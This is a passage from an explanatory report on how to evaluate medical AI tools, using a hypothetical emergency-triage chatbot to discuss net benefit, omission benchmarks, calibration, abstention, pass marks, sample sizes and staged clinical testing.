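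Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand and focused on risk, and he proposed calling them "risk cases". Leveson's criticism suggests also giving someone the job of showing that the system is unsafe. The last column of the table is a modest attempt at this. It will do little good if the developer fills it in alone, since a developer has least reason to look for the most damaging entries.

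### Weighing missed emergencies against false alarms

The two versions of Example A's chatbot differ by 100 missed emergencies and 4,900 false alarms. Choosing between them means deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more emergency. Net benefit, a measure that the statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed in 2006, puts that decision into the formula:

Net benefit = (true positives ÷ *n*) − *w* × (false positives ÷ *n*)

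Here *n* is the number of users and *w* is the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of catching an emergency. If a hospital would accept 20 false alarms for each extra emergency caught, *w* is 1/20. The table multiplies the result by 100,000, so its last two rows show emergencies caught per 100,000 users after a deduction for false alarms.

| | 95% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | Everyone sent to emergency care |
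|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 1,900 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| False alarms | 9,800 | 4,900 | 98,000 |
| Net benefit, 20 false alarms per emergency | 1,410 | 1,555 | −2,900 |
| Net benefit, 100 false alarms per emergency | 1,802 | 1,751 | 1,020 |

Which chatbot is better depends on how many false alarms we would accept to catch one more emergency, and the two are equal at 49. The program that says "not urgent" to everyone scores zero whatever number we choose, which is a much fairer result than its 98% accuracy.

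Net benefit is easy to manipulate if the developer picks the exchange rate after seeing the results. The hospital should set the rate beforehand, preferably with emergency staff and patients, who may disagree. The formula also treats all emergencies as equally serious.

### Omissions and severity

A chatbot that only judges urgency can make two kinds of error: rating a case too urgent or not urgent enough. A tool that recommends tests and treatments can make many more, including failing to recommend one the patient needs. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a benchmark that counts both harmful recommendations and harmful omissions in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), and expanded the study in 2026.

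The test cases came from real questions that primary care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford Health Care. Physicians chose 100 cases across 10 specialties and rewrote the details to protect patients, but kept the uncertainty and distractions of the originals. For each case, specialists also picked 10 changes that should make no difference to the advice, which gave another 1,000 test items.

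The researchers then listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more was an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less was an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three raters placed the action at the extreme end of the scale. A language model compared each answer with the list, and its judgements agreed with those of physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

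Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Every model did worse when irrelevant details changed.

Wu and colleagues compared the models with doing nothing, which had the potential to cause severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst model was better than doing nothing, but this is a low standard because the patients' doctors were already asking a specialist for help.

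The percentages also don't measure rates of injury. The AI marker often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it, and many omissions involved counselling or follow-up. Even so, an evaluator who checked only what the models recommended would have missed most of the severe errors.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians each worked through six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but they left out many good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them and still scored below leading models working alone. A claim about physicians who use a tool therefore needs a test of physicians using it, because the model's own score could overstate or understate their performance.

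*IatroBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, shows how much a test of harmful statements can miss. It scores six models separately for harm by commission and harm by omission, with higher scores being worse. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large were almost identical on commission, at 0.60 and 0.61, but on omission Llama scored 2.28 and Mistral 0.86. GPT-5.2 did slightly better than Claude Opus on commission (0.09 against 0.16) and worse on omission (1.13 against 0.79). That last comparison deserves some caution because an Opus model did the scoring.

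A model can do well on a measure of omissions by recommending everything. Scoring errors of commission as well discourages this, but harmless padding can still raise the score. Wu and colleagues checked for this by penalising answers longer than the experts' own, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Their instructions to the models mattered more, since asking for complete advice improved the general-purpose models but made the clinical tools worse. This is a good reason to treat the instructions as part of the version being assessed.

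#### How much worse is a severe error?

An evaluator has to weight errors of different severity to combine them into one score. Wu and colleagues count a moderate error as 8 mild ones and a severe error as 24. Rabanser and colleagues, who study AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), count a severe breach of a rule as four minor ones. Neither ratio measures how patients would value the harms. Wu and colleagues chose their weights because nearby weights produced similar rankings, which shows that the ranking is stable but not that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

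If errors are combined into a weighted score, a developer can offset a severe error by removing enough trivial ones, whatever the weights. A hospital can prevent this by setting a separate limit on severe errors.

*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) proposes replacing physicians' ratings with those of a panel of language models, which rates answers on seven kinds of harm. This would make it easier to test each new version of a medical AI system. But if most of the models miss the same harm, their ratings will outweigh those of a model that detects it, so the panel's ratings need to be checked regularly against physicians' ratings.

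### Results by subgroup

The chatbot's 95% sensitivity is an average over everyone with an emergency. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 are fluent in English and 200 are not. The chatbot could catch 97% of emergencies in the first group and 77% in the second, and its overall sensitivity would still be 95%. The smaller group would account for 46 of the 100 missed emergencies.

AMIA asks for results by age, gender, race and ethnicity, and social and economic circumstances. Developers can hide a weak result by merging a badly served group with a larger one, or by choosing the groups after seeing the data. They can also truthfully report "no significant difference" when a group was too small to reveal one. The test plan should therefore name the groups in advance and give a confidence interval for each.

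### Confidence and calibration

Some tools report a confidence level with their answers. A well-calibrated chatbot is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The usual test of calibration groups answers into bands by reported confidence and compares each band's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

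A chatbot can be perfectly calibrated and still not help its users decide which answers to check. If it is right 90% of the time and says "90% sure" after every answer, its calibration error is zero, but a nurse sees the same figure on right and wrong answers. The chatbot also needs discrimination, meaning that it states higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The chatbot that is right 90% of the time and always says "90% sure" scores 0.09. One that is equally accurate but says "99% sure" when it is right and "50% sure" when it is wrong scores about 0.025. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the score from 1, so that higher is better, and use the result as their overall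 measure of predictability.

In one study, models rated their own confidence after finishing each task. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rates, had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, had generally improved on a customer service benchmark but not on GAIA, a set of research tasks that require web browsing and handling files. Better calibration is therefore weak evidence that a tool will flag its own mistakes.

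A faulty answer key can distort these measures too. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer service benchmark. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the tasks without known errors, calibration improved markedly, because the key no longer marked right answers wrong, which had made the models look overconfident.

### Abstention

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Its test has 3,000 factual questions on subjects including health, law and software. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals and partly correct answers.

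The rates differ enormously. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, puts them at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The company also publishes a net score, in which each wrong answer cancels a right one. With the net scores, simple arithmetic fills in the rest of this table, including a rate for Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on the net score in early December:

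| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer chances to guess. The "wrong" column is the better guide to how often a model will mislead a user, and the hallucination rate is more useful for judging whether it avoids guessing when it lacks the answer.

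Which model is best also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable has the highest net score, but both Gemini models would overtake it if a wrong answer did as much harm as five right answers did good, which is plausible in medicine.

A model can get a perfect hallucination rate by refusing every question. This may help explain why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates in early December, at 8%. But guessing less doesn't have to make a model less useful. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points.

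In Example A, abstaining would mean telling the user that the chatbot can't judge the case and that a nurse needs to. Suppose it did this for 5,000 users, including 80 of the 100 whose emergencies it would otherwise have missed. The developer could then leave those 5,000 users out of the calculation and report a sensitivity of 99%. Whether the 80 were safer would depend on how quickly a nurse called them. A sensitivity figure should therefore come with the share of users who got an answer and an account of what happened to the others.

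### Consistency over repeated runs

Language models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose eight people with the same emergency each describe it to a chatbot that gives the right advice 90% of the time. If the eight answers are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

The answers may not be independent, because some cases are harder than others. A chatbot might always succeed on nine of every ten kinds of emergency and always fail on the tenth. Its success rate would still be 90%, but its chance of eight successes in a row on an emergency chosen at random would also be 90%. It would be more consistent than a chatbot whose errors are random, but it would fail everyone with the tenth kind of emergency. Taking the majority of several answers would help with random errors but not with the tenth kind. An evaluator can tell the two patterns apart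 only by running each case repeatedly and reporting the results case by case.

A developer can make the same chatbot look almost perfect by counting a case as a success if at least one of eight attempts is right. If the attempts are independent, that happens more than 99.99% of the time. This measure is useful for a programmer who can run eight pieces of code and keep the one that works, but not for a patient who has no way of knowing which of eight answers to believe.

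HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, includes a measure of a model's worst performance over several runs. An evaluator collects several answers to each conversation, keeps the lowest score and averages these scores across conversations. The benchmark was developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who wrote the marking criteria. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that performance measured this way was a third lower, and that models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. The newest of those models are now well over a year old.

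The lowest of 16 scores will usually be worse than the lowest of four, so two developers' figures are comparable only if they used the same number of runs. Inconsistent marking can also produce a low score, and many slightly incomplete answers can lower the average as much as a few dangerous ones.

Rabanser and colleagues turn their broader definition of reliability into 12 measures. They ran each task five times. They turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where possible, but results still varied, which they attribute to causes such as server load. All 15 models had low or modest consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

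Researchers measured robustness by rewording each instruction in five ways, making tools fail 20% of the time and changing the format of the data. Most models handled the failures and format changes well, but many were sensitive to the rewording. That is the more worrying weakness for a symptom checker, because patients describe chest pain in different words. Neither benchmark was medical, so a hospital would need to repeat the tests with its own cases.

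A developer can raise a consistency score by turning randomness off for the test but leaving it on in the product, or by storing answers to common questions. The test settings therefore have to match the product's. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for their measures without fixing the underlying faults could create a false sense of security.

They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving a program out of a supervised pilot, with stricter requirements for more independent programs. A program that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work. Nobody checks the advice that Example A's chatbot gives patients, so it would need to meet stricter requirements.

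## Setting the pass mark and the number of test cases

The claim for Example A's chatbot contains two kinds of pass mark. The chatbot must catch at least 95% of emergencies, which is an absolute limit that doesn't depend on anyone else's performance. It must also miss a smaller share of emergencies than the hospital's telephone nurses, which is a test of superiority over a comparator. The hospital could instead have asked for non-inferiority, which would allow the chatbot to be worse than the nurses, but only within a stated margin.

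An absolute limit is the simplest to test, but someone has to justify the number. One way is to work backwards from the harm. The hazard analysis assumed that one missed emergency in ten leads to lasting injury. If the hospital would tolerate at most five such injuries a year, the chatbot can miss at most 50 of its 2,000 emergencies, or 2.5%, so the 5% in the claim would be too lax.

Suppose the nurses miss 8% of emergencies and the hospital sets a non-inferiority margin of two percentage points. The chatbot passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference in miss rates (chatbot minus nurses) lies below two points. The hospital should have a reason for accepting a miss rate up to two points higher, such as the chatbot answering at 3 a.m. without a queue. It should also compare every new tool with the nurses, because if each tool only had to come within two points of the last one,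 three successive tools could raise the miss rate from 8% to 14%.

Testing against a narrow margin takes many cases. By the usual formula, a test would need about 2,900 emergencies in each group to give a chatbot exactly as good as the nurses an 80% chance of passing. If the chatbot missed only 5% of emergencies, about 1,060 in each group would be enough to show that it was better than the nurses. Both numbers usually fall if the nurses and the chatbot are tested on the same cases.

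IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, was the first diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised to work without a clinician reading the images. It had to meet absolute minimums for sensitivity and specificity. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 people in primary care offices, in a trial funded by its developer. They planned to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and chose the sample size assuming that the true figures were at least 85% and 82.5%. The measured sensitivity was 87.2%, with a confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%, and the specificity was 90.7%.

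The paper reports that IDx-DR exceeded an endpoint of 85% for sensitivity. The measured sensitivity was above 85%, but its confidence interval starts at 81.8%, so the trial ruled out a true sensitivity of 75% but not one of 82%. A buyer should ask whether a developer's pass mark applies to the measured figure or to the bottom of the interval.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither guidance nor a policy proposal. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), it suggests comparing many devices with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice. These could be very different pass marks. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had an average sensitivity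 of 33%, 34% or 73%. IDx-DR compares very well with those figures, although they come from other patients. It missed about one case in eight when judged against expert readers who had better photographs.

### Whether AI should have to beat people

If a regulator demands near-perfection, the wait for it harms patients. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined on schedule, and *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review, lists the scarcity of ophthalmologists among the obstacles to screening. If half of 1,000 people with the eye disease see a specialist who detects 73% of cases, specialists find 365. If software in family doctors' offices reached 80% of the 1,000 and detected 87%, it would find 696. A pass mark of 95% would keep the software out and leave another 331 people undiagnosed. The 80% figure is invented, and the result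 depends heavily on it.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) similarly argues that because human surgeons fail fairly often, a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the risk, partly by operating where a human could not. The same reasoning applies to schools. A pupil with nobody to ask about algebra homework may learn more from a program that gets one explanation in 50 wrong than from no help at all.

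Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, replies that medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement are a reason for caution. A tool can beat doctors on a measured task without improving patient outcomes.

The right pass mark depends largely on what help people would otherwise have had. Suppose nurses recognise 92% of emergencies, people deciding for themselves recognise 60%, and a chatbot recognises 85%. Users who would have decided for themselves are better off with the chatbot, but those who would have phoned a nurse are worse off. Overall, the chatbot catches more emergencies only if fewer than about 78% of users with an emergency would have phoned a nurse. A developer who chooses "no service" as the comparator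 should therefore have to show that most users had no other service.

#### Repeated and shared errors

Even if a chatbot had the same miss rate as the nurses, its errors would be distributed differently. A nurse who doesn't recognise an unusual kind of heart attack endangers only her own callers, and a colleague may notice, whereas a chatbot with the same gap may fail everyone who has those symptoms. The total number of misses could be the same, so this is a weak argument for a stricter overall limit but a good one for a separate limit on each important kind of emergency. One advantage of software is that a developer can correct a fault for every user at once.

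Chatbots at different hospitals can also make the same errors. If two hospitals' chatbots each miss 5% of emergencies independently, a patient who consults both in an emergency has a 0.25% chance of getting the wrong advice from both. If both hospitals use the same model, that chance could be close to 5%. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

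Buying models from different developers may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations were between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overlapping training data may be one cause. But some questions are hard for everybody, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. Nurses who trained from the same textbooks share blind spots too, so the useful comparison for a hospital is with how often two nurses miss the same emergency, which the forecasting study didn't measure.

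#### Responsibility

A patient harmed by a nurse's advice can complain to the nurse's employer and licensing body, but if the advice came from a chatbot, the hospital, the developer and the supplier of the underlying model may blame one another. IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts contractual liability for its results, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) points out that nobody has explained how an "average clinician" standard would fit with legal liability. Lowering the permitted error rate wouldn't settle who pays when an error happens. The hospital can address that in its contract, and should do so before patients use the tool.

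### How many emergencies without a miss?

Once the hospital has chosen a limit, it can work out how many test cases it needs. Suppose a chatbot misses a share *p* of emergencies. It catches any one of them with probability 1 − *p*, and catches *n* independent ones in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital wants a run so long that a chatbot right at the limit would have only a 5% chance of managing it by luck:

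(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is roughly 3 ÷ *p*. The table gives *n* from the exact formula, rounded up, and the number of randomly chosen users needed to include that many emergencies at Example A's prevalence of 2%.

| Miss rate to rule out | Emergencies needed, no misses | Users needed, no misses | Emergencies needed, one miss |
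|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2,950 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 149,750 | 4,742 |

Ruling out a miss rate of 1% therefore takes about 15,000 users, and someone has to find out which of them really had an emergency. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take everyone who used the chatbot over a year and a half.

By the same rule, if a tool has made no errors in *n* cases, the highest error rate consistent with that result is about 3 ÷ *n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) applied this to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could have been as high as 0.4% or 12%. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique based on one such series.

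The 95% confidence describes the test, not the chance that the chatbot is safe. A chatbot that misses exactly 5% of emergencies will pass a 59-case test about one time in 20. The test can also fail a good chatbot. One that misses only 1% of emergencies has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59 cases and failing. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a chatbot with a miss rate far below the 5% limit, or a larger test that permits a few misses.

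The figure 3 ÷ *n* is an upper limit on the error rate, not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that it is deliberately pessimistic and can mislead when people compare options. If a chatbot has caught 59 emergencies out of 59 and nurses have missed 20 out of 1,000, comparing the chatbot's upper limit of 5% with the nurses' measured 2% would make the chatbot look worse because its test was smaller. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" instead of conservative, by combining the test result with other knowledge about the risk. A safety case would also need evidence for that other knowledge.

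#### After one miss

If the chatbot misses one of 59 emergencies, the upper limit on its miss rate rises from 5% to 7.8%. To get back to 5%, the hospital would need to test 93 emergencies in total, with only one miss.

However, the hospital can't simply add 34 cases after seeing the miss. That policy would give a chatbot with a true miss rate of 5% a second way to pass, raising its chance of passing from just under 5% to about 7.5%. If the hospital wants the option of a larger sample, it has to include that option in the plan and make the test stricter to compensate.

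The miss also needs a clinical investigation. If the chatbot overlooked a stroke because the user wrote "my face feels funny", it may also overlook strokes described in many similar phrases. The hospital should test those phrases before it tries to measure the miss rate more precisely.

#### Subgroups

An overall sample of 59 emergencies provides very little information about any one group of patients. In the earlier example, people who were not fluent in English had 200 of the 2,000 emergencies. To find 59 emergencies in that group by random sampling, the hospital would need about 590 emergencies in all, or 29,500 users. It could recruit more people from the group, but it would still need 59 emergencies among them.

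If the hospital wants the same assurance for six separate groups, it needs to test 354 emergencies in total, and the chatbot must not miss any. A chatbot that misses 1% of emergencies in every group would have only about a 3% chance of passing all six tests. In practice, the hospital would have to use larger samples that allow some misses, or accept a looser limit for small groups and watch those users closely.

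### Cases that are not independent

The formula assumes that the test cases are independent. Ten rewordings of one patient's symptoms are not ten independent cases, because a chatbot that recognises the heart attack in the first version will probably recognise it in most of the others. The same caution applies to ChatGPT Health's 64 responses on asthma and diabetic emergencies.

Statisticians often make a rough correction for this. If cases come in groups of *m*, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then:

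Effective number of cases = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

Suppose a developer tests 30 patients' stories in ten wordings each and reports 300 successes out of 300. If ρ is 0.8, those responses provide about as much information as 37 independent cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate is about 8% instead of 1%. Patients from the same clinic also tend to be alike, because they share doctors, local illnesses and ways of describing pain. If the developer tests 30 emergencies from each of ten clinics and ρ is only 0.05, the 300 cases provide about as much information as 122 independent cases.

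If every test succeeds, the results don't vary, so the evaluator can't estimate ρ from them and has to take a value from earlier studies or assume one beforehand. If all the patients come from one clinic, no correction will show how the chatbot would do at another.

### Enriched samples

A hospital that can't recruit 15,000 users can enrich its sample by seeking people who are more likely to have the condition. Abràmoff and colleagues needed 149 people with diabetic eye disease and 682 without it. Partway through, following their written plan, they began recruiting people with high blood sugar. Of the 319 such recruits they could fully assess, 101 (32%) had the disease, compared with 97 of 500 (19%) among everyone else.

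Enrichment makes some results harder to interpret. For example, it inflates the positive predictive value. If half the test cases were emergencies, the version of the chatbot with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 90%, compared with 16% on the hospital's website.

The cases added by enrichment may also be easier or harder to detect than usual. IDx-DR detected 37 of the 38 sight-threatening cases (97%) but 136 of the other 160 (85%), so its sensitivity would look better in a sample with more severe disease. The researchers had planned to correct specificity for enrichment, which raised it from 89.5% to 90.7%. They planned no correction for sensitivity, because enrichment was partly meant to find more severe cases.

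For Example A, the emergency department's records are an obvious source of extra cases, but they omit people who stayed at home, such as a man who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion. These are the people the chatbot is supposed to help. The hospital could use enriched cases for an early estimate of sensitivity, then measure false alarms on ordinary users and follow up a random sample of those the chatbot told to stay at home.

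### Fixing the rules before seeing the results

Selective reporting can defeat any pass mark. If a chatbot misses 5% of emergencies and its developer runs the 59-case test 14 times with fresh cases, the chatbot has about an even chance of getting at least one perfect score. Moving the alert threshold or reclassifying a missed case as "not really an emergency" after seeing the answers has a similar effect.

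The IDx-DR trial had strong protections against this. The developer fixed the software and its threshold before the trial started, and an outside company locked the system and held the results where the developer couldn't access them. The statisticians did not look at results partway through. The trial would succeed only if both sensitivity and specificity passed.

The plan should also specify how to count people without a usable result. In the trial, 40 participants had no completed reference grading. When the researchers recalculated the results as if IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval that stayed above 75%. Another 33 people had photographs that the software rejected as too poor to read, and ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower sensitivity to about 83%. That would be about right if the clinic sends such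 patients home, but too harsh if it sends them to a specialist.

According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper also favours setting acceptance criteria in advance, but the FDA is asking for advice on sample sizes. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) complains that the FDA's paper doesn't discuss how developers should arrive at the criteria, which she thinks should arguably come before any discussion of test methods.

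### Failures too rare to test for

Some failures are so harmful that even one in 1,000 is too many, but testing for much lower rates takes too long to be practical. To rule out a miss rate of one in a million, the hospital would need about three million emergencies without a miss, which would take 1,500 years at 2,000 emergencies a year.

Littlewood and Strigini worked out what failure-free running can establish about a program when there is no other reason to trust it. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50:50 chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. To have the same chance of running a billion hours without a failure, it would first have to complete a billion failure-free hours. If the requirement is a million hours and the test lasts only 1,000, nearly all the confidence has to come from what people believed before the test.

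Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion by calculating test times in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

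Running several programs and taking a vote would solve the problem if they failed independently, but in experiments, separately written programs have tended to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini explain that one program's failure on an input is a sign that the input is difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. The same applies to a second chatbot that checks the first.

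Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. A computer could quickly present three million invented patients to a chatbot, which makes it look like a candidate. But they point out that someone must also determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the test. Invented patients will also have only the illnesses and phrasing that their author or another model gave them.

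A hospital can still test for a miss rate of 5% or 1%. Littlewood and Strigini accept that testing can support modest claims if the test cases resemble those seen in use. Their argument applies to developers who claim an error rate of one in 100,000 after 300 good results.

#### What other evidence can add

A developer's track record is evidence of reliability, but weaker evidence than people tend to think. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has produced *n* successful products out of *n*, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in 12, even if the new product is just like the old ones. A mathematical proof can show that software matches its specification, but not that the specification covers everything that happens to real patients. Combining several kinds of evidence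 gives more confidence than any one kind, but Littlewood and Strigini think it is not enough to show that a failure rate is extremely low.

It is often better to ensure that nobody's life depends on such a rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. Any further safety had to come from separate mechanisms. In Example A, the fixed rule that shows emergency advice for chest pain and breathlessness is one such mechanism. It is simple enough for an engineer to check every path through it, and it works even if the language model misjudges the case. A nurse who calls back users with certain symptoms would be another, and she should share fewer of the chatbot's errors than a second language model would.

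The remaining evidence about rare failures can come only from use. In its paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices cleared, strongly supports the idea, partly because it would save those companies money. Lenz notes that the FDA's earlier guidance allows this trade-off, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept it in practice. Monitoring could eventually cover far more emergencies than any trial, but the first patients would be using the tool before anyone knew how often it failed.

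## Testing with real users in real work

Those first patients face less risk if the hospital has already tested the chatbot in stages. Evaluators of medical tools usually start with past records, then move on to a silent trial, simulated patients, supervised use and a randomised trial. Later stages tend to cost more or expose patients to more risk, so it is better to find the worst faults early.

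| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show | Main cost | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | Accuracy on many cases with known outcomes | What people do with the output | Obtaining data and reliable diagnoses | To reject a poor tool |
| Silent trial | Accuracy on current patients, and how many alarms staff would get | Whether staff would act on the alarms | Connecting the tool to live records and following up patients | To choose an alert threshold |
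| Simulated patients | Failures in conversation, including in rare emergencies | How ill or frightened people behave | Writing cases and paying actors or volunteers | To decide whether real patients should try the tool |
| Supervised use | Whether the tool works in a real clinic | What would happen without the supervisor | A clinician's time for every case | To justify a larger trial, or continued use with the same supervision |
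| Randomised trial | Whether people do better with the tool than without it | Rare harms, or the effects of a later version | Many patients and many months | To support a claim of benefit in similar places |

### What each stage adds

Past records are better for testing a sepsis alarm than for testing Example A's chatbot. A hospital's records contain what a nurse or doctor wrote down after questioning the patient, which may be very different from what the patient would have typed.

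A silent trial uses live cases, which raises an ethical problem when the tool detects something that staff have missed. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Half the clinicians used it, while it ran silently for the other half. One patient in the silent group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the tool had logged several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. Korom and colleagues judged the death potentially preventable. Before a silent trial, a hospital should therefore decide whether anyone will watch the results as they arrive, and what would justify stepping in.

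Silent running can also miss practical faults. After AI Consult went live, its replies slowed because so many clinicians were using it at once. Penda's staff found this by watching clinicians at work.

Simulated patients can be actors, volunteers following a script, or language models. Researchers can also type in written cases, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did with ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that this test was too much like an exam, because it made the chatbot choose from four lettered options and discouraged it from asking questions. They tested five newer models on 17 scenarios, using both exam-style prompts and messages like those a patient might write, and found that the format affected the measured error rate. This is a good reason to treat Ramaswamy and colleagues' 52% failure rate on asthma and diabetic emergencies as a result for that format.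 It doesn't show that the service is safe, since neither study tested people describing their own symptoms.

#### Supervised use

In supervised use, real patients use the tool while a clinician stands ready to intervene. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 100 patients at a Boston primary care clinic. Each patient discussed their symptoms with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. One of seven physicians watched each chat through a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if the patient was in danger or very distressed, if the conversation could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked.

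The physicians never had to stop a chat, which, by the 3 ÷ *n* rule, is consistent with a true rate of stopped chats of up to about 3%. They also talked to each patient afterwards and corrected any errors, so the study can't show what would have happened without this follow-up. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that they corrected or added to as many as six chats.

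The clinic's staff had already ruled out anyone who needed emergency care. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who could only use a phone. The result supports a larger trial of interviews before appointments, but it provides little evidence about a tool like Example A's chatbot, which is mainly meant to recognise emergencies.

Evaluators who didn't know which was which rated AMIE's and the doctors' lists of possible diagnoses similar in quality. The doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. However, the doctors had received AMIE's transcript and summary before the appointment, so the study did not compare AMIE with unaided doctors.

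#### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to use the tool or go without it. With enough people, the groups should be alike in everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the tool. Trials of tools for clinicians often randomise the clinicians instead of the patients, because a doctor who has learned something from the tool can't forget it for the next patient. These trials need more patients, because patients who share a doctor are not independent cases.

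Not every tool needs a randomised trial. If software drafts appointment letters and staff can easily correct them, a supervised pilot may be enough. A trial matters most when the benefit depends on how people respond to the tool, or when the developer claims that it will improve patients' health.

### When members of the public use a chatbot

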